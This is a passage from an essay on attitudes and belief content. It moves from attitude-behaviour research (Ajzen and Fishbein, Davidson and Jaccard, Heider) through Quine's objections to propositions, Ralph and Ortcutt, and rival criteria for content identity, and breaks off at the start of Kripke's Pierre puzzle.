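The matching rule also affects when two attitude objects count as different. On Thurstone's scale, two people have the same attitude when they are at the same point on the same line, but this presupposes that we know what the line is about. Ajzen and Fishbein would count Zelin, taking Zelin, and taking Zelin tonight as three different objects, and someone may like one without liking the others. The rule puts no limit on how finely we can divide objects (taking Zelin tonight in the kitchen, with water), so the researcher stops when the question is as specific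 as the behaviour they want to predict.

This practical convention works quite well for prediction, but it doesn't settle whether Mara has one attitude or two when the questionnaire asks about "Zelin" and "the white tablet", which are the same thing. LaPiere's hotelkeepers may have had a similar problem, since the two polite people at the desk were "members of the Chinese race" but may not have seemed like the guests that phrase brought to mind.

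### The contraception study

Davidson and Jaccard (1979), in *Variables that moderate the attitude-behavior relation*, tested the rule on 244 married women in a city in the American Midwest. They surveyed the women three times over two years about having children and using oral contraceptives. The more closely the attitude question corresponded to the behaviour, the higher the correlation. Armitage and Christian give the correlation with pill use as .08 for attitudes toward contraception in general and .57 for a more specific attitude. Squaring these correlations shows that the general attitude accounts for less than 1% of the variation in pill use, and the specific one for about 32%. Macmillan's textbook summary, *Predicting Behavior*, adds that pill use correlated with women's attitudes toward the pill itself.

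This result may seem to favour propositional content. "Birth control" names a thing, whereas "taking the pill" is most of a clause. Adding who takes it and when gives something that a woman could believe, want or intend, such as that she take the pill this year. It also makes sense that a rating of taking the pill should better predict whether she takes it. A woman may favour birth control and still not take the pill, because she is trying for a baby or relies on another method. Her behaviour depends on how she and the pill are related in her plans, and a rating of birth control doesn't measure that.

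But Davidson and Jaccard changed only the object the women were rating. A woman's attitude to taking the pill is still a position between favourable and unfavourable, and it still leaves out her reasons. Moving from "birth control" to "the pill" replaces a broad object with a narrower one without adding a proposition. If propositional content made the difference, it would be hard to see why a plain rating of religion predicts 100 religious behaviours taken together so well. How closely the questions match the behaviour explains all of these results, so the study gives little independent support to replacing the attitude construct.

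Some studies did compare statements of belief with statements of feeling. In 1971 Kothandapani measured belief with statements like "Birth control will help me postpone childbirth as long as I want" and feeling with statements like "The very thought of birth control disgusts me", and used a third set for intended behaviour. All three sets correlated strongly with contraceptive use (median .68), with only some indication that the behavioural items correlated more strongly than the others. Thomas Ostrom's similar measures of attitudes toward the church had a median correlation of .19 with behaviour such as attending and donating. Ajzen and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the statements matched the behaviour, because Kothandapani asked about using birth control whereas Ostrom asked about the church in general.

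Belief items had no clear advantage in either study. But the researchers converted the belief items to scale scores, as Thurstone had done, which discarded most of what distinguishes one belief from another. A fairer test would be to find people who give the same rating for different reasons, change one of their beliefs, and see whether their behaviour diverges as expected from those beliefs. Mara's behaviour should diverge from that of the patient who takes Zelin to sleep.

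Matching the attitude question to the behaviour has limits. In Davidson and Jaccard's study, attitudes predicted behaviour less well after two years than after one, and less well when the outcome depended on events outside the women's control. For example, wanting to have a child doesn't guarantee conceiving. Neither better questions nor a complete list of what the women believed and wanted would remove this gap between attitude and outcome.

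### Heider's triangles

Psychology also had a theory that related several objects at once. In 1946 Fritz Heider introduced balance theory, which assigns a plus or a minus to each of the three links between a person, another person and some third thing. Liking is a plus and disliking is a minus. Heider also allowed "unit" links, such as owning something or having made it, which don't involve liking. The triangle is balanced if multiplying the three signs gives a plus. People tend to find unbalanced triangles uncomfortable and try to change them.

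Suppose Mara likes her doctor, her doctor favours Zelin, and Mara dislikes Zelin. The signs are plus, plus and minus, so the triangle is unbalanced. Mara could restore balance by coming to like Zelin, coming to dislike her doctor, or deciding that her doctor doesn't favour Zelin. Three separate ratings couldn't explain why her opinion of Zelin is related to her opinion of her doctor.

The third way for Mara to relieve her discomfort would be to change a belief. Heider was describing the situation as the person in it sees it, so the link between the doctor and Zelin stands for what Mara thinks her doctor favours. She would be just as uncomfortable if the doctor secretly thought Zelin was useless. Her triangle therefore contains two of her own likes or dislikes and one belief about someone else's attitude, but the theory represents all three with the same kind of line.

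We can extend the signs to medicines by using a minus for preventing and a plus for causing. Mara dislikes rashes, so if she thinks that Zelin prevents them, she has two minuses, and liking Zelin balances the triangle. If she thinks that Zelin causes them, disliking Zelin balances it. The three signs represent more than a simple rating of Zelin could, and they may be enough to predict whether she likes it.

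A plus or minus sign is not enough to specify what she believes. "Prevents" and "dislikes" both get a minus, and "causes" and "owns" both get a plus. Multiplying signs also ignores direction, so believing that scratching causes the rash gives the same result as believing that the rash causes scratching.

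## 1943 to 1977: Quine's objections to propositions

A psychologist recording Mara's belief would have to write down whether she thinks that scratching causes the rash or that the rash causes scratching. According to Salmon in *Puzzles about Intensionality*, the standard view is that the things people believe are propositions.

W. V. Quine, a logician at Harvard, argued against that view for decades. In *Replies*, Quine (1968) gave two reasons for rejecting both propositions and attributes, such as being a spy. First, nobody had said clearly when two propositions or two attributes are the same. Second, names don't work the same way inside a belief report as they do elsewhere, a problem he had been writing about since 1943.

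### The argument from identity

Quine never set out the argument about sameness in one place, but it comes to this:

1. A theory should posit a kind of thing only if it can say when we have one thing of that kind and when we have two.
2. Two sentences express the same proposition when they are synonymous.
3. There is no clear standard for when two sentences are synonymous.
4. So a theory should not posit propositions.

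The demand in the first premise goes back at least to Quine's essay *On What There Is* (1948). There he mocked people who believe in merely possible objects, such as the possible fat man in a doorway and the possible bald man in the same doorway. He asked whether they are one possible man or two. In a passage that the website Aphelis reproduces, he also asked what sense there could be in talking of things that we can't meaningfully call identical or distinct. *Speaking of Objects*, an address he published in 1958, puts the demand as a slogan, "no entity without identity".

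In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) applied the demand for a standard of identity to propositions. Part of learning the word "apple" is learning what counts as the same apple turning up again, and he thought "proposition" made little sense without a comparable standard. The usual standard was synonymy, by which two sentences express the same proposition if they mean the same thing. Quine applied this standard only to what he called eternal sentences, whose truth doesn't depend on who utters them or when. "The door is open" isn't eternal, so we would first have to specify which door and what time.

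Quine (1951) makes the case against synonymy in an earlier essay, *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, where he attacks the idea that some truths, called analytic, are true purely because of what words mean. "No bachelor is married" looks analytic because we can swap "bachelor" for its synonym "unmarried man" and get a truth of logic. But Quine points out that this explanation relies on synonymy, which needs clarifying as much as analyticity does.

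*Quine on the analytic/synthetic distinction* (Speaks, 2005) lists definition, interchangeability and semantical rules as ways Quine considered to clarify analyticity. Dictionary definitions don't help, because lexicographers report synonyms that already exist. Interchangeability is more promising. Perhaps two expressions are synonymous if we can always exchange them without making a true sentence false. In a simple enough language, though, "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" pass this test, assuming that every creature with one has the other. Adding the word "necessarily" makes the test stricter, since creatures with hearts don't necessarily have kidneys. But if "necessarily" applies to exactly the analytic truths, we need to understand analyticity before we can use the test. Quine said the account was not quite circular, but had the form of "a closed curve in space".

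Quine (1956), in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes*, reported a proof that logical equivalence, a standard that doesn't mention meaning, fails for attributes, given the logic of Russell and Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica*. If logically equivalent conditions always give the same attribute, then so do any two conditions that happen to be true of the same things. Having a heart and having a kidney would then be one attribute, which the standard rules out because the two phrases aren't logically equivalent. Quine acknowledged that a defender of attributes could keep the standard by giving up some of the logic.

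Logical equivalence is also too coarse a standard for identifying beliefs. Even a specialist may take arbitrarily long to discover that two sentences are equivalent, and until then she may believe one and not the other. Rudolf Carnap and others proposed finer standards, but Quine objected that these still relied on a broad notion of synonymy. He agreed that people have intuitions about which sentences are true by meaning alone, but he thought these intuitions came in degrees, whereas two propositions are either identical or not.

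### Translation

By 1960 Quine had a more ambitious reason for denying that there is a standard of synonymy. Suppose two linguists each write a manual for translating an unfamiliar language into English. Quine thought both manuals could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say, even though each linguist would reject some of the other's translations. The two translations of a sentence might even differ in truth value. If sentences expressed propositions, at most one of these translations could be right, but nothing about the speakers' dispositions would show which. Quine called this the indeterminacy of translation, and concluded that the search for a standard of identity for propositions was "a mistaken ideal" rather than an unsolved problem.

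The philosophers H. P. Grice and P. F. Strawson thought this kind of scepticism went too far. They argued that if it makes no sense to say that two sentences have the same meaning, it makes no sense to say that a sentence has a meaning. Quine replied that a sentence can be meaningful without there being an object that is its meaning. Similarly, we can do something for Mara's sake without there being an object that is her sake.

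That reply seems right, but it shows only that propositions don't follow from meaningfulness, not that nothing settles which sentences mean the same. For the second claim, Quine assumes that any difference in meaning must show up in people's dispositions to use language. He described this as a modest demand for "a rough characterization" of synonymy in behavioural terms. But people have no reason to grant the assumption if they think that the workings of a speaker's brain, or her history with the things she talks about, could also make one translation right. The argument against propositions is therefore about as strong as the case for limiting the evidence to behaviour.

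### The substitution test

Quine's other complaint was about names. "Cicero" and "Tully" name the same Roman, so we can usually replace one with the other without making a true sentence false. "Cicero denounced Catiline" is true, and so is "Tully denounced Catiline". In the substitution test, we check whether we can still make this replacement when the sentence appears inside a longer one.

A name in a sentence doesn't always simply pick out its object, and sometimes the reason is obvious and uninteresting. Kaplan observed in *Quantifying In* that the letters of "nine" occur in "canines", where they have nothing to do with the number. Quine's own example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, is better: "Giorgione was so-called because of his size." The painter was also called Barbarelli, but "Barbarelli was so-called because of his size" is false. In the original sentence,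 "Giorgione" picks out the painter and also supplies the word that "so-called" is about.

Belief reports seem to fail the test too. Tom might believe that Cicero denounced Catiline without believing that Tully did. Quine called such contexts referentially opaque. To reach this verdict, we have to get from what Tom says to what he believes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out two principles for doing so, adapting one of Saul Kripke's:

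- If someone sincerely and reflectively accepts a sentence that they understand, they believe what it expresses.
- If they sincerely reject the sentence or withhold acceptance from it, they don't believe what it expresses.

Tom accepts "Cicero denounced Catiline" and rejects "Tully denounced Catiline", so the first report is true and the second false. The principle about rejection is easier to doubt. Perhaps Tom does believe that Tully denounced Catiline, but fails to recognise this belief when he hears it expressed with the name "Tully". Philosophers who think that substitution never makes a belief report false have to say something like this.

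If substitution does fail in belief reports, there is a problem with ordinary statements such as "There is someone Ralph believes is a spy." Logicians read "Someone is a spy" as "There is an x such that x is a spy", which is true if at least one person satisfies the condition "x is a spy", whatever we call that person. Likewise, "There is an x such that Ralph believes that x is a spy" makes sense only if each person either satisfies "Ralph believes that x is a spy" or doesn't, whatever we call them. But if substitution fails, we can get a truth by using one name for a person and a falsehood by using another, so there is no answer to whether the person himself satisfies the condition. Quine called putting "there is an x" outside a belief report and "x" inside it "quantifying in", and he considered it illegitimate.

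### Ralph and Ortcutt

Quine noticed that "Ralph believes that someone is a spy" can mean two different things. It can mean that Ralph believes there are spies, as nearly everyone does, or that there is a particular person whom Ralph believes to be a spy. Quine called the first notional belief and the second relational belief.

Desires have the same ambiguity. Someone who says "I want a sloop" may have a certain boat in mind, or may just want what Quine called "relief from slooplessness". If Witold wishes for a president, he may have a candidate, or he may only want his country to have that form of government. If he rated how much he favours "a president" on a questionnaire, he could give the top rating in either case, though we would expect him to campaign for somebody only if he had a candidate.

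To see what goes wrong with relational belief, suppose Ralph has several times glimpsed a man in a brown hat under questionable circumstances, and suspects the man is a spy. Ralph also knows vaguely of a grey-haired, respected member of the community, whom he remembers seeing only once, at the beach. He doesn't realise that these are the same man, Bernard J. Ortcutt.

Ralph would sincerely deny that Bernard J. Ortcutt is a spy. If we say that he believes Ortcutt is a spy, on the grounds that Ortcutt is the man in the brown hat, we attribute to him a belief that he denies. We could say instead that he believes that the man in the brown hat is a spy and doesn't believe that the man at the beach is. These reports are compatible as long as both are opaque. But then we no longer say how Ralph is related to Ortcutt himself, and it still seems true that there is somebody he suspects.

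Quine's solution was to let belief relate more than two things. Notional belief relates Ralph to a proposition, while relational belief relates Ralph, the attribute of being a spy, and Ortcutt. We can write the relational form as B(Ralph, being a spy, Ortcutt), where B stands for believing. Similarly, if Tom believes of Cicero and Catiline that the first denounced the second, we get B(Tom, denouncing, Cicero, Catiline).

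This looks much like Russell's analysis of Othello's belief about Desdemona and Cassio, but Russell was trying to do without propositions altogether, whereas Quine kept them for notional belief and added the longer relations. Quine let us replace "Cicero" with "Tully" in the last two places of the relation, because those places are for the men themselves, but he didn't let us freely exchange descriptions of the attribute. Since "Ortcutt" is now outside the opaque part, we can say that there is an x such that B(Ralph, being a spy, x).

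Quine's verdicts in 1956 were as follows.

| Report | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Ralph believes that the man in the brown hat is a spy | True |
| Ralph believes that the man seen at the beach is not a spy | True |
| Ralph believes that Ortcutt is a spy | False |
| Ralph believes being a spy of Ortcutt | True |
| Ralph believes not being a spy of Ortcutt | True |
| Ralph believes being both a spy and not a spy of Ortcutt | Does not follow |

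So Ralph isn't contradicting himself, because we can't combine the two relational beliefs into one. But if all we know is that he believes being a spy of Ortcutt and also believes not being a spy of Ortcutt, we can't predict whether he will smile or call the police when he next sees Ortcutt. We also need to know whether Ortcutt will be wearing the hat, and that Ralph thinks of the spy as the man in the hat.

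The same is true of Mara and the white tablet. On the relational reading, she believes of the tablet that it prevents a rash, yet she still walks to the pharmacy. Relational reports identify the things her beliefs concern, but notional reports better explain what she does about those things.

### The shortest spy

In 1956 Quine thought that we could generally move a name out of the that-clause, a step he called exportation. For example, if Ralph believes that Ortcutt is a spy, we could infer that Ralph believes of Ortcutt that he is a spy. Kaplan showed that this inference isn't always valid.

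Suppose Ralph believes there are spies but suspects nobody in particular. He also believes that no two spies are exactly the same height, so he concludes that one spy is the shortest and that the shortest spy is a spy. If exportation is valid and there is in fact a shortest spy, then Ralph believes of that person that he or she is a spy, so there is somebody whom Ralph believes to be a spy. Anyone who can reason this way could come to suspect a particular person without investigating anyone, and Quine's distinction between notional and relational belief would mostly disappear.

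Robert Sleigh had found the same problem independently, using the youngest spy instead of the shortest. Quine accepted the objection in 1968 and gave up exportation as a general rule, remarking that he had luckily made no use of it in 1956. This isn't quite true, since he had used it to infer from Ralph's belief that the man at the beach is not a spy that Ralph believes of Ortcutt that he is not a spy.

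Kaplan proposed a repair, on which Ralph believes of Ortcutt that he is a spy if Ralph has a suitable name for Ortcutt and believes the sentence formed by putting that name before "is a spy". A suitable name must refer to Ortcutt, have come to Ralph through some causal connection with Ortcutt, and be vivid enough to bring him to Ralph's mind. "The man in the brown hat" qualifies because of those glimpses. "The shortest spy" doesn't, because Ralph worked it out from general principles without any contact with the person it describes.

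Quine admired this account, which explained relational belief in terms of notional belief. He thought a threshold of vividness was roughly the right idea, though vague. But the account requires some names for a thing to count for more than others, and Quine eventually decided that there was no way to tell which. In *Intensions revisited* (1977) he argued that what we count as knowing who someone is depends entirely on what we want to know. We may have the face and want the name, or the reverse. Knowing the man in the brown hat only by his hat may be enough for Ralph to follow him down the street but not to find his address.

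Quine concluded that relational belief means nothing definite apart from a particular situation and its purposes, and he dropped it from his strict account of belief. This was a considerable retreat from 1956, when he had called statements of relational belief indispensable. We can still say that Ralph suspects a particular person, provided the context makes clear what kind of identification is at issue.

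### Sentences instead of propositions

Even if we give up relational belief, we still have to account for notional belief, which Quine had explained using propositions. In 1956 he had already suggested using sentences instead. Rather than saying "Ralph believes that there are spies", we would say that Ralph believes-true the sentence "There are spies". Sentences have a clear standard of identity, since two written sentences are the same if they are spelled the same. Quotation is also opaque, which explains why substitution fails.

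Ralph doesn't have to speak English for this to work. Quine was happy to say that a mouse afraid of a cat "fears true" an English sentence. He compared this to describing a prehistoric ocean current as clockwise, which we can do even though there were no clocks then.

The logician Alonzo Church had already objected to analyses of this kind. The same string of letters could by coincidence mean something else in another language, so we have to say which language we have in mind. Suppose we do, and compare these two reports:

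- Ralph believes that there are unicorns.
- Ralph believes-true "There are unicorns" in English.

If both reports are translated into German, a reader who knows no English can learn what Ralph believes from the first but not from the second. The second still contains the English words "There are unicorns", because the report is about those words. Church argued that since the translations give different information, the original reports can't have meant the same thing.

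Quine replied that Church was relying on sameness of meaning, a notion Quine rejected. He had claimed only that the new report would serve any purpose worth serving, not that it meant the same as the old one. This is consistent, but it will persuade only people who already doubt synonymy. One can also put Church's point in terms of purposes. A German pharmacist who reads in German that Mara believes Zelin prevents a rash can predict what she will buy. If the report only quotes an English sentence that she believes-true, he also needs a translator, and Quine thought two translators could disagree without either being wrong.

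Quine was more bothered by having to mention languages at all. It is unclear when we have one language and when two, so languages seemed to fail his own demand for clear identity conditions. He therefore proposed relating the sentence to a speaker, so that Ralph believes-true "There are spies" in *my* sense. This avoids counting languages, but it requires some account of what a speaker's sense is.

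Treating sentences as the objects of belief also produces too many beliefs. "Zelin prevents a rash" and "Zelin keeps skin free of rashes" are spelled differently, so they count as different objects of belief. Quine saw that this could undermine claims like "Paul and Elmer agree on just three things", since the number might become infinite, but he thought such claims were odd and that we could do without them. They are less odd in psychology, where the result of Fishbein's sum depends on whether the two Zelin sentences express one belief or two. If they express one, counting beliefs by spelling gives the wrong result.

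In *Word and Object*, Quine found a more drastic option just as appealing. We could stop treating "believes" as a relation between a person and anything else, and treat "believes that there are spies" as one long description of Ralph, just as "sleeps" is a short one. There would then be no objects of belief to identify. But we could no longer say that Paul believes something that Elmer doesn't, since there would be no "something" to believe. Quine thought we might learn not to mind. By 1968 he was less sure, and said Israel Scheffler had made a strong case that the loss was more serious than Quine had supposed. It would certainly be serious for the replacement proposal, which relies on saying that two people have the same belief or that one person has changed hers.

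### The double standard

Quine didn't think belief reports were fit for strict science, whatever the objects of belief may be. He compared them with indirect quotation. If Mara says "This stuff stops my rash", quoting her exact words reports a physical event. If we say that she said that Zelin prevents rashes, we have changed the wording, and how far we may change it depends on why we are quoting her. Her doctor might accept the change, but a lawyer might not. For this reason, Quine thought the same report could be true on one occasion and false on another, and that sometimes there was no saying which it was.

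When we report a belief, there may be no actual words to compare the report with. Quine described reporting a belief as a kind of acting, in which we imagine ourselves in the state of mind of another person, or even a mouse, and say what would then come naturally to us.

Quine thought some belief reports were acceptable, such as "He believes there is a rabbit there". It means roughly that the man would assent to some sentence that he uses in response to the same stimulations that would prompt us to assent to "There's a rabbit". For a dog, we could replace assent with some other distinctive reaction to rabbits. This analysis works best for beliefs about what is in front of someone. It helps much less with Mara's belief that Zelin prevents a rash, since no single look or smell would prompt her to agree.

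Quine therefore adopted a double standard. He was willing to talk about beliefs and wishes in daily life and informal reasoning, and didn't think we could manage without such talk. But he wanted to describe the ultimate structure of reality in a vocabulary with "no propositional attitudes but only the physical constitution and behavior of organisms". He thought the fundamental laws of a science would probably need this stricter vocabulary too.

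Quine accepted that people have inner states. The philosopher Gilbert Harman had suggested treating beliefs as hypothetical states of the nervous system, and Quine said in 1968 that this was just the status he thought they should have. He objected to treating what such a state represents as an objective fact about it.

The double standard fits some attitude research well. Researchers can use the strict vocabulary to report that Mara ticked the printed sentence "Zelin prevents rashes", since this describes her behaviour and only quotes the sentence. Thurstone's scoring didn't require them to say exactly what she believed. Fishbein's and Heider's theories do, since each explains what people feel or do by what they think is the case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine*, Quine counted psychology, economics and history as sciences. He would have had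 to say that they use his second-class vocabulary where they explain most.

### Does anything meet the demand?

Before giving up propositions because we can't say when two of them are the same, we might ask how well other entities we accept meet that standard. Classes meet it very well, since two classes are the same if they have the same members. Quine preferred classes to attributes for this reason, though the test is only as clear as the identity of the members.

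Criteria of identity are less clear for physical things. Béziau notes in *Quine on Identity* that, for Quine, a river is the result of identifying river stages with one another. Geographers must still decide which of two upper branches is the river and which is the tributary. A course handout, *Things and theories* (2019), lists among Quine's views that ordinary language has no precise criteria of identity for objects. So he can't have thought that people talk nonsense whenever they lack such criteria.

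The established sciences don't always supply clear criteria of identity either. Biologists disagree about whether the ability to interbreed or a recent enough shared ancestry makes two populations the same species, and the two rules give different counts. Physicists say that a helium atom has two electrons, but their theory doesn't let them label one electron and find the same one again later. Linguists study languages, though Quine himself didn't know how to count them.

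Quine could answer that these cases are different. We may be unsure where one species stops, but biologists can at least say what kind of evidence would count for or against drawing the line in a certain place. With propositions, he thought, two translators could have all the evidence there is and still disagree. This answer depends on the indeterminacy of translation. Without it, propositions look less like sakes and more like species, which scientists posit, argue about how to divide up, and find useful anyway. (The computer scientist John McCarthy later rejected the demand for beliefs altogether.)

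The strict demand would also not protect the attitude construct, because Ajzen and Fishbein divided attitude objects only as finely as their predictions required. Someone who wants to replace attitudes with beliefs could do the same, counting two beliefs as one whenever separating them makes no difference to what Mara does. By that rule, believing that Zelin prevents a rash and believing that the white tablet prevents one would still be two beliefs.

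## 1947 to 1990: Rival rules for when two beliefs have the same content

Counting Mara's beliefs by what they lead her to do may be enough for one patient and one medicine. Quine wanted a rule that covers any two contents, and several philosophers offered one. A rule is coarser if more sentences express the same content under it, and finer if fewer do. A rule that is too coarse implies that people hold beliefs they would reject, and one that is too fine implies that people who seem to agree believe different things.

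"Zelin" and "the white tablet" aren't ideal for comparing the rules, because "the white tablet" is a description that could have fitted some other drug. Suppose instead that the tablet in Mara's cabinet is stamped "Ostrel", a second brand name for Zelin. Mara accepts "Zelin prevents a rash" but not "Ostrel prevents a rash".

### Four rules

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names Jaakko Hintikka, Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis as the main defenders of the view that a proposition is a set of possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things could have been. On this view, two sentences have the same content if and only if they are true in exactly the same worlds. On Hintikka's account, Mara believes that Zelin prevents a rash if Zelin prevents one in every world compatible with what she believes.

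Nathan Salmon and Scott Soames, among others, returned to something like Russell's theory of 1903. On their rule, two sentences have the same content if and only if they combine the same objects, properties and relations in the same way. "Zelin" and "Ostrel" both contribute the drug itself.

Frege and Alonzo Church built contents out of senses, which are ways of thinking about things. For them, two sentences have the same content if and only if they combine the same senses in the same way. Gareth Evans gave a test for whether the senses differ, which Rattan and Durand quote in *Mates and the hierarchy* (2022). Two sentences differ in content if someone could understand both and coherently accept one while rejecting the other or staying undecided about it.

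In *Meaning and Necessity* (1947), Rudolf Carnap proposed a rule that compares sentences. He held that we can't always replace "it is raining now" with an equivalent sentence inside "John believes that it is raining now". He therefore required the two sentences to be intensionally isomorphic, which means that they are built in the same way and their corresponding parts are L-equivalent. Two parts are L-equivalent if the rules of the language alone guarantee that they apply to the same things.

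The table applies all four rules to some pairs of sentences. "Arithmetic is incomplete" is short for Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent, checkable list of axioms leaves some truths of arithmetic unproved.

| Sentences | Sets of worlds | Objects and properties | Senses | Intensional isomorphism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Zelin prevents a rash" / "Ostrel prevents a rash" | Same | Same | Different | Different, unless the rules of the language link the names |
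| "2 + 2 = 4" / "Arithmetic is incomplete" | Same | Different | Different | Different |
| "London is pretty" / "Londres est jolie" | Same | Same | Same, if the two names share a sense | Same, if the two names are L-equivalent |
| "Lawyers are wealthy" / "Attorneys are wealthy" | Same | Same | Same | Same |

For every pair in the table, we can find or imagine someone who accepts one sentence but not the other. So each verdict of "same" needs an explanation of what that person is doing.

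### Only one necessary truth

The worlds rule leaves the most to explain, because it gives all necessary truths the same content. Under this rule, "2 + 2 = 4" has the same content as the theorem that arithmetic is incomplete, yet most five-year-olds know the first and can't entertain the second.

The rule also implies that people believe everything that follows from their beliefs. This is sometimes an advantage, since it accounts for tacit beliefs, such as the belief that there are fewer than nine planets. But it includes even consequences that are very hard to derive.

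Stalnaker's defence starts from the role of beliefs in guiding action. A believer distinguishes between ways the world might be, and does what would satisfy her desires if the world were one of the ways she thinks possible. This account fits a dog scratching at the door as well as it fits Mara, and doesn't require the dog to have sentences in its head. Stalnaker treats apparent ignorance of mathematics as ignorance about language. On his view, the five-year-old believes the one necessary truth, but doesn't know that "Arithmetic is incomplete" expresses it.

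This seems reasonable for the child, who doesn't know the word "incomplete". It is less convincing for a student who knows what all the words mean and how they combine, but hasn't seen the proof. The facts she knows about language entail that the sentence is true, so under the worlds rule she should already believe that it is.

Replacing worlds with smaller circumstances doesn't solve the problem either. Soames, in *Why the Traditional Conceptions of Propositions can't be Correct*, argues that the trouble returns however small we make them, provided that names contribute only the things they name. With Mara's medicine, the argument could go like this:

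1. Mara believes that "Zelin" names Zelin and "Ostrel" names Ostrel.
2. Zelin is Ostrel, so this has the same content as the claim that "Zelin" names Zelin and "Ostrel" names Zelin.
3. In any circumstance where that claim is true, some one drug has both names. So we can add "and some one drug has both names" without changing where the claim is true, and therefore without changing its content.
4. Anyone who believes two claims joined by "and" believes each of them.
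5. So Mara believes that some one drug has both names.

Mara doesn't believe this. A defender of circumstances could give up the second step by holding that the names contribute more to the content than the drug they name. Soames and Salmon can keep the second step because, on their view, the longer claim in the third step has a different structure and so a different content.

### True but misleading reports

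The Russellian rule still counts the Zelin belief and the Ostrel belief as the same belief. So if Mara believes that Zelin prevents a rash, "Mara believes that Ostrel prevents a rash" is also true, though she would deny it.

Salmon, Soames and others reply that this report is true but misleading. If John never drinks, it is true but misleading to say that he is sober today, because that suggests he sometimes isn't. Similarly, the report about Ostrel suggests that Mara would accept a sentence containing "Ostrel". She believes the content in one way but not in another, so her rejecting it in one way doesn't show that she doesn't believe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares that inference to inferring from the fact that Sally didn't walk to school naked that she didn't walk to school.

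On this view, people can even believe something and its negation without being irrational, as long as they believe them in different ways. But Stephen Schiffer pointed out that this excuse isn't always available. Mara's doctor knows that Zelin is Ostrel. He believes that Mara believes that Zelin prevents a rash, and he also believes that she doesn't believe that Ostrel does. By the Russellian rule, he believes a proposition and its negation. He seems perfectly reasonable, yet he doesn't have two ways of thinking about the drug that he fails to connect. (Salmon has replied to this objection.)

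It is also unclear how the misleading suggestion arises. On H. P. Grice's theory of conversation, hearers can work out what a speaker suggests by starting from what the sentence literally says. Few people think the reports about Zelin and Ostrel literally say the same thing, so most hearers seem unable to start there.

The best argument for the Russellian rule is that it lets people share a belief about something even when they think of it differently. Mara knows Zelin as the pills in the blue packet and her doctor knows it as a molecule, yet they can both believe that it prevents a rash. But someone who replaces the attitude construct with Russellian beliefs must also record how Mara thinks of the drug in order to predict whether she will take the tablet or walk to the pharmacy.

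### Too many senses

The Fregean rule includes ways of thinking in the content, so it gives the right prediction about the pharmacy, but it has trouble explaining how people share beliefs. When a survey finds that many patients believe that Zelin prevents a rash, they probably think of Zelin in many ways, and no single sense of "Zelin" covers them all. A Fregean can reply that their senses only need to be similar enough. But the standard of similarity must be strict enough to keep Mara's Zelin belief and Ostrel belief distinct, and nobody has found an obvious threshold.

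Evans's test may also distinguish too many contents. Suppose that "brother" means "male sibling". It seems possible to wonder whether all brothers are male siblings without wondering whether all brothers are brothers. If this is coherent, the contents differ, and "male sibling" can't be the correct analysis of "brother". We could reply that anyone who wonders whether all brothers are male siblings doesn't fully understand the word "brother". This reply is often plausible, but then we can't apply the test without first deciding who fully understands the words involved.

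### Mates against synonyms

Carnap's rule requires only that corresponding parts be L-equivalent. Church (1954) showed in *Intensional Isomorphism and Identity of Belief* that this is too weak. Let P mean "is less than 3", and let Q be true of a positive whole number n if there are positive whole numbers x, y and z such that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ. No number above 2 has Q, by Fermat's Last Theorem, so P and Q are true of the same numbers. Nobody had published a proof of the theorem by 1954, and Church supposed that there was one.

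If the language has P and Q as simple words, they are L-equivalent, and Carnap lets us swap them. A mathematician who thought Fermat was wrong would have believed that some number has Q but not P. By Carnap's rule, she would also have believed that some number has P but not P. But nobody believes that contradiction just because they doubt a difficult theorem.

Church therefore replaced L-equivalence with synonymy. He also let a single word match a phrase with the same meaning, so that "fortnight" can match "period of fourteen days", and called the new rule synonymous isomorphism. The rule draws fine distinctions. Church said that "period of fourteen days" and "period of two weeks" aren't synonyms, and that people overlook this because everyone knows the multiplication table. He admitted that he had decided arbitrarily which of them "fortnight" means, since the dictionaries don't agree. The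 best defence of rules like Carnap's and Church's is that we can write down rules of synonymy for an invented language. For English, Church had to make one up, so Quine could still complain that the standard he wanted was missing.

In 1950 Benson Mates had raised a problem that affects any rule on which two different sentences ever have the same content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Alonzo Church* gives a version with lawyers:

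- Nobody doubts that whoever believes that lawyers are wealthy believes that lawyers are wealthy.
- Nobody doubts that whoever believes that lawyers are wealthy believes that attorneys are wealthy.

The first sentence seems true. The second seems false, because some philosophers have doubted whether synonyms are always interchangeable in belief reports. Their doubts are enough to make it seem false, even if they are mistaken. But the only difference between the sentences is that one has "attorneys" where the other has "lawyers", so if synonyms can always replace each other, the two sentences must have the same truth value.

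Hilary Putnam concluded that taking this seriously would mean no two different words are synonyms. He avoided that result by treating the repetition of a word as part of a sentence's structure. The first sentence uses "lawyers" in both places and the second doesn't, so the two sentences can differ in content even though "lawyer" and "attorney" mean the same thing.

Church denied that anyone has the doubt that Mates described. German has no single word for "fortnight", so a sentence containing that word and the same sentence with "period of fourteen days" have the same German translation. Translated into German, "Mates doubts the one but not the other" becomes a contradiction. Church thought it couldn't matter which language we reason in, so Mates must have been doubting something about English words, namely whether everyone who fits "believes that it lasted less than a period of fourteen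 days" also fits "believes that it lasted less than a fortnight".

It is hard to see how someone who knows English could doubt that without having the doubt Church ruled out. Tyler Burge made roughly this objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a person can't infer a claim about attorneys from a claim about the word "attorney" without knowing what the word means. But Church stipulated that the doubters know English well enough not to be wondering what "fortnight" means, so this reply doesn't seem to help him.

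Rattan and Durand offer a Fregean explanation. Frege held that words after "believes that" refer to their usual senses. After two such phrases, as in "doubts that whoever believes that", words would then refer to ways of thinking about those senses. So "Greek" and "Hellene" could have the same sense but be linked to different ways of thinking about it, which would make them interchangeable in simple belief reports but not in Mates's nested ones. This fits the puzzle, but it requires words to have senses at higher and higher levels, and Donald Davidson doubted that anyone could learn such a language.

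### Pierre and London

In 1979 Saul Kripke showed how translation, which looks like the safest case in the table, can go wrong. Pierre grows up in France speaking only French. He hears wonderful things about a city called Londres and comes to accept "Londres est jolie". Later he moves to an unattractive part of London and learns English from his neighbours, without translating anything into French. He accepts "London is not pretty" but still accepts the French sentence, never realising that London is the city he heard about.

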